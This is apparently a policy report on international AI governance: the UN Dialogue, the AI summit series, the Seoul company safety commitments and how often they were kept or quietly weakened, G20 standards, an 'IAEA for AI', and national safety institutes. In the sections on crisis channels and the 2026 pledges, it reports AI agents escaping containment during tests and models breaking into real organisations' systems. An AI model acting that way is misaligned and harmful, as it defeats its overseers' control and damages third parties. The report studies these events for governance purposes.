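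The Dialogue may not last, because the General Assembly will review it in the session that starts in September 2027 and can decide whether to continue it. Before then, the Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The chairs must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The result could be firmer than the first summary, because governments will have to accept the wording.

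### Whether the two series compete

Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that UN officials say the Dialogue should complement other efforts, not centralise them. The Swiss government seems to agree, since Rösti used the Dialogue to announce the dates of its summit.

The work would divide easily between the two series if the summits kept to frontier AI. A smaller group could discuss how to test and control the most capable models, while the UN dealt with access, skills and the concerns of countries without frontier companies. But the summits have moved towards the UN's subjects. The New Delhi Declaration, for example, deals mostly with matters that the UN now covers with more countries and the support of a secretariat. A minister who attends the meeting in New York in May may reasonably ask what the one in Geneva will add seven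 weeks later.

International meetings on AI compete mostly for officials' time. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, governments discussed AI at the G7 summit in France, an American summit on technology supply chains, the UN Dialogue and two other UN forums in Geneva, and a large conference in Shanghai. Even a rich country has only a few officials who understand frontier AI and can speak for their government. If they spend the summer travelling between general discussions, they have less time for the detailed work on testing.

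### A channel for a crisis, or a drain on attention

Supporters of regular meetings can point out that they create deadlines. Companies promised at Seoul to have their safety frameworks ready for Paris, and Bengio's team scheduled its reports around the summits. Both would have been easier to postpone without a date and an audience.

The meetings also bring American and Chinese officials together. According to Dennis and colleagues, the summit series and the UN were the only AI forums in which China considered itself a founding member, and the UN was badly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers. If an AI system caused an international emergency, officials who had already worked together would find it easier to talk.

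This second benefit is real but easy to exaggerate. When AI agents escaped containment in 2026, the last summit was over, the next was not due until June 2027, and the series had no secretariat that could call an extra session. Officials may have telephoned people they had met at earlier summits, but Bengio took the matter to the UN Security Council in September. A crisis channel needs named contacts who answer at any hour, which the summit series has never had. The interim meetings that Velasco and colleagues recommended would have shortened the wait, but they would not have served as a crisis channel.

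The series' shift in focus is a stronger objection to it than the money and time it takes. Six million francs is very little for a government, and a senior official can spare two days a year. But after Seoul, the hosts moved steadily away from the risks that had justified the first summit. More meetings did not prevent this, and each one gave a new host a chance to change the subject.

Many later participants never agreed to Britain's purpose. Governments told the UN that they wanted capacity first, so hosts who broadened the agenda were giving most countries what they asked for. If Britain had insisted in 2023 that every future summit deal only with catastrophic risk, it might have had trouble finding hosts.

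Britain could still have asked for less, with each host agreeing to reserve one session for the latest edition of Bengio's report and another for governments to say what they had done about their earlier promises. This would have required no secretariat or treaty, and the host could have filled the rest of the programme as it liked. A later host could have dropped the two sessions, but it would have had to explain why.

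## Rules for developers, and the voluntary commitments made instead

Governments can issue declarations, commission reports and keep meeting without changing what any AI company has to do. Some of the people who advised them wanted the early summits to go further and agree on a regulatory blueprint, a model of the rules that each country would then write into its own law.

### What a blueprint would have to settle

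The drafters of a blueprint have to answer at least five questions:

1. Which models do the rules cover?
2. Which tests must a developer run, and at what stage?
3. Who judges the results? It could be the developer, a private auditor or a government agency, and some proposals add an international body that certifies whole states.
4. What happens when a model fails? The developer might have to add safeguards, delay the release or stop training.
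5. Who pays if a model passes and then causes harm?

The answers depend on one another. A government that lets developers evaluate their own models will probably want heavy liability to keep them honest. Once a model has passed a government's test, its developer will argue that it should not be liable for harm from problems the test missed.

The International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, made one of the more specific proposals before the Seoul summit of May 2024. *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, by Behrens, Janků and colleagues, called on governments to agree on three rules. Governments would treat any model trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations as high-risk and regulate it "accordingly". They would forbid developers to publish such models for anyone to download and modify. They would also ban "long-term planning agents" until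 somebody could prove them safe.

Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) by the tokens (pieces of text) it trains on, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵, operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. The main attraction of a computing threshold is that a regulator can check this figure from a company's records before the model exists.

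The ban is much harder to apply. Behrens and colleagues define a long-term planning agent as a system that can devise and carry out complex, multi-step strategies, partly in pursuit of goals that it generated itself and that its makers cannot see. They concede that current tests cannot clearly document or predict such goals, so an inspector would have no way to tell whether a given agent was banned. Removing hidden goals from the definition would make the ban enforceable, but it would then cover many of the agents that leading companies now sell for long software projects.

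The briefing therefore answers the first question and part of the fourth. It does not specify which tests to run, who would judge the results or who would be liable. These are significant omissions, but a short paper for ministers could hardly have included everything, and governments could in principle have agreed on the threshold first and the rest later.

### Why the first summits could not agree on one

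In November 2023 the four governments whose rules mattered most for frontier AI had four different ideas of what such rules were for.

| Government | Approach in November 2023 | Main duty on developers of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | One law for all of AI, with stricter duties for riskier uses | Still under negotiation |
| United States | Company promises and a new executive order | Report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the results of safety tests, to the government |
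| China | Separate regulations for particular kinds of AI service | Pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, and keep to content rules |
| United Kingdom | General principles that existing regulators apply in their own fields | None in law |

Common rules would have required Britain to legislate after Sunak had promised not to rush, and the EU to reopen a bill it was trying to finish. The American duties rested on an executive order, so making them last would have required an act of Congress. China had the strictest rules in force, but they dealt largely with what chatbots may say, and no Western government would have copied them. At Bletchley, delegates described their own frameworks. According to the Chair's Summary by the UK government, many of them held that rules could work together without being uniform.

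The second obstacle was that testing methods were immature. A week before the summit, the UK government suggested nine practices to companies in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, but warned that practice was "still evolving". At Bletchley, some participants wanted governments to set a maximum rate at which a model may fail or surprise its users. Others wanted an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. Nobody knew how to measure that rate across everything a general-purpose model can do, or how to build such a switch. Participants also debated whether openly published models were a danger or a help to safety research, a question the think tank's briefing treats as settled.

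Computing thresholds also go out of date, and it is not obvious whether governments should then lower or raise them. Suppose engineers learn each year to reach the same ability with half the computing. After three years, a company can use 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations to build a model that once took 10²⁵, and the rule no longer covers it. Behrens and colleagues therefore wanted governments to lower the threshold from time to time. The think tank CFG later added a note to the web edition, *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, saying that governments should raise the threshold once people come to regard models of that size as safe.

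A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to catch only models nobody understands yet has to rise as frontier models use more compute. The briefing does not favor either aim. A threshold on training compute also misses improvements from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question.

EU legislators found a workable answer a month after Bletchley. They also set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, but only as a presumption, and let the European Commission change the figure or add a smaller model to the list. Governments could have copied this in a blueprint if they had shared a body they trusted to change the figure, but in 2023 they had none.

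### What waiting costs

One objection to waiting for better tests is that governments pass national laws in the meantime. Once a law exists, officials, companies and lawyers organise their work around it and resist changing it. Garfinkel and Heim made this argument about China before the Bletchley summit, and it applies just as well to Europe. The EU's compute threshold was already a tenth of the one in the American executive order, and California's 2025 law used the executive order's figure.

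However, the laws have diverged less than this argument implies. The EU and California both regulate frontier developers through a document the developer writes itself, and companies had started writing such documents before either law applied. The laws differ in scope, but a large company can do most of the preparation for both with the same work.

Governments did not have to settle every part of a blueprint before acting, as CLTR had argued about reporting duties. In 2023 they could have agreed to require companies to appoint an executive responsible for risk and to let auditors check whether the companies follow their own procedures, and left the thresholds for later.

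### How long a binding text took

The Council of Europe's convention on AI gives an idea of how long a binding treaty might take. The Council, which has 46 European member states and is separate from the EU, set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible. A second committee began negotiating in 2022. The Council adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The convention needed five ratifications, three of them from Council members, to take effect. Negotiation took about two years, and the whole process up to adoption took nearly five, even though most of the governments involved shared a human rights court and China did not take part.

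Even then, the negotiators left out much of what concerned people at Bletchley. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state may either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or deal with the risks by other suitable means.

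Private companies build frontier models, and some of the most serious risks from these models arise in research or concern national security. The convention is therefore weakest in the areas that a blueprint for frontier AI would most need to cover. Its drafters were not trying to write such a blueprint, and it does commit governments to protect people from the governments' own use of AI. But its history makes it hard to believe that delegates could have produced binding rules for developers in the few weeks before Bletchley.

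### The testing understanding at Bletchley

Ten governments, the EU and ten companies produced the statement on testing at Bletchley. In it, the governments also set out plans to exchange staff, work towards shared testing methods and develop shared standards "in due course".

British ministers described the testing plans in stronger terms than the participants had. A week later they told Parliament that there was a joint agreement to test frontier models before and after release (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The UK government also announced that companies would no longer be solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. But the government's text of the statement does not commit any company to hand over a model by a certain date or give anyone the power to delay a release. The Chair's Summary goes a little further, recording that the companies would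 "support" independent testing of their next models.

By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to give Britain's institute early access to their models had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Government testers did get early access to some important models later that year, so a voluntary arrangement can apparently work, but the companies decided when it started.

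Britain had more immediate success with a simpler request. It asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and seven did: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ministers could set a deadline and check whether the policies had been published. They used the same method at the Seoul summit.

### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu AI from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that four more had joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. These were 01.AI and MiniMax from China, and Magic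 and Nvidia from the United States. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most important developers, did not sign.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it manages severe risks, before the Paris summit of February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full, sets out the steps. A company assesses the risks of its model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It defines thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without precautions. It explains which precautions will keep the risk below those thresholds, and what it will do if they are not enough. In the extreme case, it commits not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

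That last promise is stronger than anything governments had agreed to. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them. Outsiders have no guaranteed role, since the signatories promise only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved.

| Question | The think tank's briefing | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, and planning agents | Those that match or exceed the most advanced |
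| Which tests? | None named | The company chooses |
| Who judges? | Nobody named | The company, with outside input "as appropriate" |
| What happens on failure? | A ban on planning agents until proven safe | The company promises to hold the model back |
| Who is liable? | Not covered | Not covered |

Several people who praised the commitments expected laws to follow. Bengio said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay a foundation for national regulation.

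### How many companies delivered

Nobody had the official task of checking, so outside researchers did it. METR keeps a list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, which summarised its existing practices; Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices |
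| Published none (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that all three Chinese signatories did not fulfill their commitments. The number of companies with a framework was still twelve in September 2026, according to a researcher who collected every published version.

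Whether twelve out of twenty is a good result depends on what the companies would have done anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, and the commitments drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). These three could keep the central promise with almost no effort. The other nine published theirs afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, more than half of all the frameworks date from 2025. The deadline was in February of that year. So the summit probably made several companies write a document they would otherwise have written later or not at all.

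### What the frameworks are worth

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored each of the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

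All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept. They used words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many kept their discretion over the most important decisions, for example by writing that they "may consider" pausing development.

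The benchmark is demanding, since young industries seldom manage risk as well as airlines do. It is also partly SaferAI's own, because one of the study's authors had led the earlier work that proposed it. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. Comparing companies with the best existing frameworks is more telling because it avoids the problem of the demanding benchmark. The study calculated that a framework matching the best company score on each criterion would get 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who decides and who audits.

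*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 had kept them unevenly, doing best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

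A company can also comply with its framework by rewriting it. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued the first version of its policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by 2026, with five of the versions issued that year. The Seoul signatories had agreed that they could change their approaches if they told the public and gave reasons.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 individual company commitments through twelve revisions and recorded whether each had become stronger, become weaker or disappeared. Of the changes traced, 75 per cent weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then checked what a member of the public would learn from only the company's own account of each revision, such as an announcement or a list of changes. These accounts reported 36 per cent of significant changes clearly, mentioned 34 per cent only vaguely and omitted the other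 30 per cent. Companies failed to report 70 per cent of weakenings clearly, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

These figures call for some caution because an AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu checked about a third of the entries individually, and no second person coded them independently. The system was a Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, though every quotation it used matched the original documents. Weakening a commitment can also be reasonable, such as when a company drops a test that turned out to measure nothing.

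Still, the overall direction fits what others expected. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. Some frameworks formalize this by measuring a model's risk against what competitors have already released. The companies also differ greatly in how they explain revisions to their frameworks. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed at Seoul.

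### From promise to law

The strongest defence of the Seoul commitments is that legislators later made use of them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must keep a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material change, to publish the change and a justification for it. The state can fine a company up to a million dollars for each violation of the company's own framework.

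These laws turn part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty for the developers they cover. Some participants at Bletchley had suggested roughly this when they proposed putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing. The change took less than two years from the Seoul summit, less time than the Council of Europe needed, because neither legislature had to wait for the other.

But the laws have the same weaknesses as the frameworks. California's legislators left much of the content to the companies, and Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. A company that can be fined for breaking a precise promise has a reason to make a vague one. The fine is also small next to the money in the industry. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven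 months, and a million-dollar fine is about two millionths of that. Companies can also still make silent changes, because the justification rule requires them to explain why they revised a document but not to list what they altered. Zhu proposes requiring the list as well, which would cost companies almost nothing.

### The pledges of 2026

Events in 2026 exposed a different gap, in the handling of risks that arise before any decision to release a model. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during internal training and security tests. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The Seoul companies had promised to assess risks during training only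 "as appropriate", and people had mostly discussed testing as a way to make models safe to release, although in these cases the tests themselves created the danger.

The companies responded with more promises. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, followed. That is far more than Britain's institute could get in early 2024. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". They want each company to name the person who can halt a system and to show that somebody has used or tested that power. The Seoul commitments required neither.

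The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It provides for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Audits and oversight were among the gaps that Stelling and colleagues had found, so the accord addresses the right problems.

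Observers disagree about where the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI leads. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* took it as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path to an industry-run standard, but found some questions unanswered.

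Within weeks, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia made another set of pledges, agreeing to ten principles for responsible development after a meeting with King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* on 4 December. It is too early to judge either text. The largest American developers have now promised to behave responsibly at Bletchley, at Seoul, in Washington and in Scotland, and each new promise is useful only if it adds something outsiders can check.

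### Standards talks in the G7 and G20

Governments could also work toward a blueprint through technical standards, which describe how to test or measure something and which national laws can cite. Participants at Bletchley agreed that the world needed common, scientifically measurable safety standards. They expected the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct to become the baseline for leading developers. G7 leaders discussed AI again at their summit in France in the summer of 2026, but China is not a member, so a G7 standard applies to Chinese developers only if they choose to adopt it.

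The G20 includes China, along with Russia, India and the EU. Its innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and issued a joint statement on 2 September 2026. In the part on standards, one of six, the ministers encourage work on how to measure AI, and hope that AI will help officials compare countries' technical rules and avoid duplicate testing (G20, 2026). They set no safety tests or thresholds, and instead affirm that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Relying on consumers' choices is reasonable for most products, but a customer cannot tell whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon, and the stranger's victims do not choose the model.

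The ministers also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). Under these principles, governments should apply each sector's existing rules where they can, and write new ones only for problems that existing law cannot deal with. They should also weigh what people lose when regulation delays a useful technology. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, called the agreement "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial* (2026).

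TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* described the principles as favouring rules about demonstrated harms over rules about hypothetical risks. The adopted wording is milder. No existing sector regulator is responsible for a model that evades its developer's control, so a government could cite the principles for a frontier AI law as easily as against one. The ministers also called on members to develop their own policies and preserve "national sovereignty", which leaves the EU free to keep its AI Act.

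The ministers also did not settle who should write international standards. The Carolina Principles refer to voluntary, industry-led standards. China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, told the same meeting that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Both governments endorsed the statement, which was meant to prepare for the G20 leaders' summit in Florida in December.

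## A new international body, and the national institutes founded instead

AI companies mostly write and check their own safety frameworks, and governments have no international body that could check them instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that academics, companies and world leaders, including António Guterres and the Pope, proposed founding one in 2023. Many of them called it an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

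Supporters of a new body suggested it could inspect AI developers, certify governments' rules, set technical standards or run shared research. Organisations already do each of these jobs for other technologies, but none is a close model for an AI body.

### Inspecting developers

The atomic agency sets nuclear safeguards, monitors whether states keep to them, and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how the monitoring works. Inspectors track all of a country's nuclear material by comparing the accounts with what they find on site. Between visits they rely on seals, cameras and tamper-evident devices. If this doesn't provide enough information, the agency can start a special inspection. It can also report a violation to the UN Security Council, which decides how to respond.

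Most states accept nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They also promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty does not require the nuclear powers to accept inspections, so an exact copy for AI would exempt the United States and China, whose developers most need inspecting.

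Nuclear inspectors can also measure material. If a state reports 100 kilograms of enriched uranium and they find 90, they know to ask about the rest. But a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* argues that training a model is still a very physical activity. It projects that, if trends continue, the largest training runs will need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of advanced chips by 2030. Inspectors could hardly overlook a site like that. But running a model takes far less computing than creating it, as Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) note in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, so inspectors could find every large training site and still miss a stolen copy.

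Inspectors might leak secrets. Scholars believe that some states used the atomic agency to learn about other countries' technology, and an AI inspector might see training methods that rivals want. The agency has some practice at keeping secrets. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, it began to consider intelligence from governments. It let only a few staff see this intelligence and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Trager and colleagues still expect leading AI states to withhold some information.

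The strongest objection is political, since the leading AI powers lack a common interest and each wants to stay ahead of the others. The nuclear powers, by contrast, agreed that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous, and all of them gained by stopping it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that most analyses stress the limits of the comparison. Critics commonly mention the International Atomic Energy Agency's difficulties with enforcement and the speed of AI development.

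Supporters of an international AI agency point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency started small. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It now has 178 member states. An AI agency could also grow step by step, but it would probably not have decades to do it.

### Certifying governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, audits whether governments properly oversee their airlines, airports and aircraft, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground a plane, but American regulators can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short, and China and the EU have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to reach the largest markets therefore has to regulate them well. ICAO also helps states whose oversight is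 inadequate. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there.

In August 2023 Trager and his eleven co-authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft, proposed a similar system for civilian AI. It would work like this:

1. Governments, with advice from companies and outside experts, agree on minimum standards.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and regulates its own companies. It might license training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips.
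3. A new International AI Organization audits each state, and certifies it if its laws meet the standards and its officials can enforce them.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell AI chips to those states.

Certification could depend on adopting the trade bans. Governments usually struggle to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave it to the others. Under this rule, a government would have to enforce the bans to keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement might collapse if a few key markets left.

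The proposal avoids some of the problems with inspection because national regulators deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors do not need to see the leading models. A state without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the report, suggests that the system could start with just a few major states.

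The trade ban works only if customs officials can recognise the goods. Suppose a state stays outside the system and sells AI-based goods worth *V* to certified states each year. Meeting the standards would cost it *C*, and officials would catch a fraction *p* of its goods. The state gains by joining only if

*p* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose *V* is $10 billion and *C* is $3 billion. If officials catch everything, the state would lose $10 billion by staying out, so it joins. If they catch a fifth, it would lose only $2 billion, which is less than *C*, so it stays out.

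For aircraft, *p* is close to 1, because a plane has to land at an airport. But nobody can tell by looking at a car whether its engineers used an uncertified model to write the software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products, and expect that trade controls would have to keep evolving as a result.

The ban would work best against small states that need large markets. It would be much harder to use against the United States, because many countries rely on American models. If it refused to seek certification, other governments would have to give up those models or drop the ban.

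Trager and colleagues also give aviation's success a little too much weight. They point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even as passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines and instruments must account for much of this improvement. Besides, no government gains when another country's planes crash, but one may well gain if lax rules help its companies take the lead in AI.

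Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to agree on milestones for the new regime, and they wanted governments to settle its structure within six months. This was far more modest than founding the organisation at the summit, but the British hosts still left the proposal off their list of objectives.

### Setting standards and pooling research

A body that only sets standards needs much less power. The International Organization for Standardization, whose voting members are national standards bodies, was founded without a treaty. It has published more than 24,500 standards, which governments are free to ignore.

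Standards for frontier AI are difficult to set because a few companies have most of the expertise, and some standards would reveal what they know. For example, officials who set a computing threshold need to know how efficient the best training methods have become. A state could recommend a threshold without explaining it, but other states would then have less reason to adopt it.

The usual model for shared research is the physics laboratory CERN. About 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries do most of the work on its projects. Its convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results. The physicist John Ellis writes in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) that keeping its distance from military work played a key role in making CERN a global centre.

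Some supporters of a "CERN for AI" want it to build the most advanced models itself, so that companies and countries have less reason to race. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, and both rules would cause problems for such a laboratory. A frontier model has obvious military uses, and publishing how to build one would help anyone who wanted a dangerous copy. The laboratory would also have to compete with companies that already have the chips and the staff.

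A laboratory for safety research fits the model better, because researchers can safely publish most methods for testing and controlling AI. Companies could use its findings, but the laboratory could not require them to.

### What founders have to settle

The founders of a treaty organisation must write a statute setting out its jobs and powers, and agree on a budget, a host city, members and voting rules. Voting is especially hard because powerful states may stay away if they have too little influence, while other states will object if the powerful have too much. Trager and colleagues describe several compromises. Founders can weight votes by the size of each economy, give some states permanent seats, or require consensus, which in practice tends to favour the powerful. A rule like the International Atomic Energy Agency's could also work for AI. The agency reserves ten board seats for whichever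 states are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time.

Founding an international body can take years. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Governments approved its statute on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, after enough of them had ratified it. The process took more than three and a half years, even with the support of the United States.

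Founders can set up an international body faster without a treaty. The G7 quickly set up the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, once the French and American governments supported it. But informal bodies still need members who want the same thing.

### South Korea's call for a UN organisation

At Bletchley, one government did ask for a new body. On the first day, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, according to The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023). President Yoon Suk Yeol said by video the next day that his country supported the idea.

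It is hard to tell what the organisation would have done. The ministry's own account, *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), mentions no powers, budget or members. It also reports that the Korean delegation favoured minimal regulation to avoid slowing the industry's growth, so Lee was probably not thinking of strict inspections.

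*Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2023) reported that South Korea planned an AI Global Forum to help launch the organisation. The forum took place in Seoul on 22 May 2024, alongside the second summit. By then Lee was talking about AI safety institutes instead, and he expected the next summit to bring more collaboration on them, Fox News (2024) reported.

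The UN did later create its scientific panel and its Dialogue, but neither can inspect a company or certify a government.

### The national institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. At Bletchley, Sunak and Harris each presented plans for one. Britain's was the first in the world, and OECD (2026) describes it as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. It grew out of a taskforce that had been working since April 2023, so Britain had a team in place before the summit.

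The main advantage of a national institute is that a government can found it alone. Ministers need money and staff, but they do not have to negotiate a statute or share out votes. A government can also trust its own institute with secrets it would never show an international inspector. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that Britain's institute has won enough trust from leading companies to help test models before release, which no other independent body has managed to the same degree. But it is not a regulator and cannot block a release.

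National institutes can also duplicate one another's work or reach different conclusions about the same model. At Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to launch a network of institutes, which the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page called the first of its kind. The network first met that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany, Italy and China are not members, although Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement. Kenya joined without having signed it.

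### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. A second exercise, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in these exercises. Every time, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the second exercise, for example, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the grading guide, while Kenya graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers.

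Kenya had a larger part in the third exercise. Its staff designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran them and scored the results with its own tools. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", which more money on the same terms would not close. Canada was in much the same position, with no record that it ran a model in any exercise, so national wealth cannot fully explain the gap. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

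The tests found problems that a company testing mainly in English could miss. In Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a disclaimer and then partial instructions for something harmful. The automated graders in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network, so none helped check the work in Telugu and Hindi.

The national institutes' work is useful, but it is far from international oversight because the institutes had no joint authority over the companies whose models they tested.

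### New names and fewer joint tests

Governments have since dropped the word "safety" from the names of the most important institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. UKTN (2025) reported that the change signalled a focus on national security, while the OECD describes the new mandate as broader, covering both safety and security. In June 2025 the American government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The United States then did not take part in the exercise on agents.

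The network also changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes what the network had already been doing, and a government that dislikes talk of AI safety may find it easier to stay in a network for measurement.

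The lack of new tests is more worrying than the names. As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The institutes may be sharing results in private, but their last published test of agents came almost a year before OpenAI's agents escaped containment.

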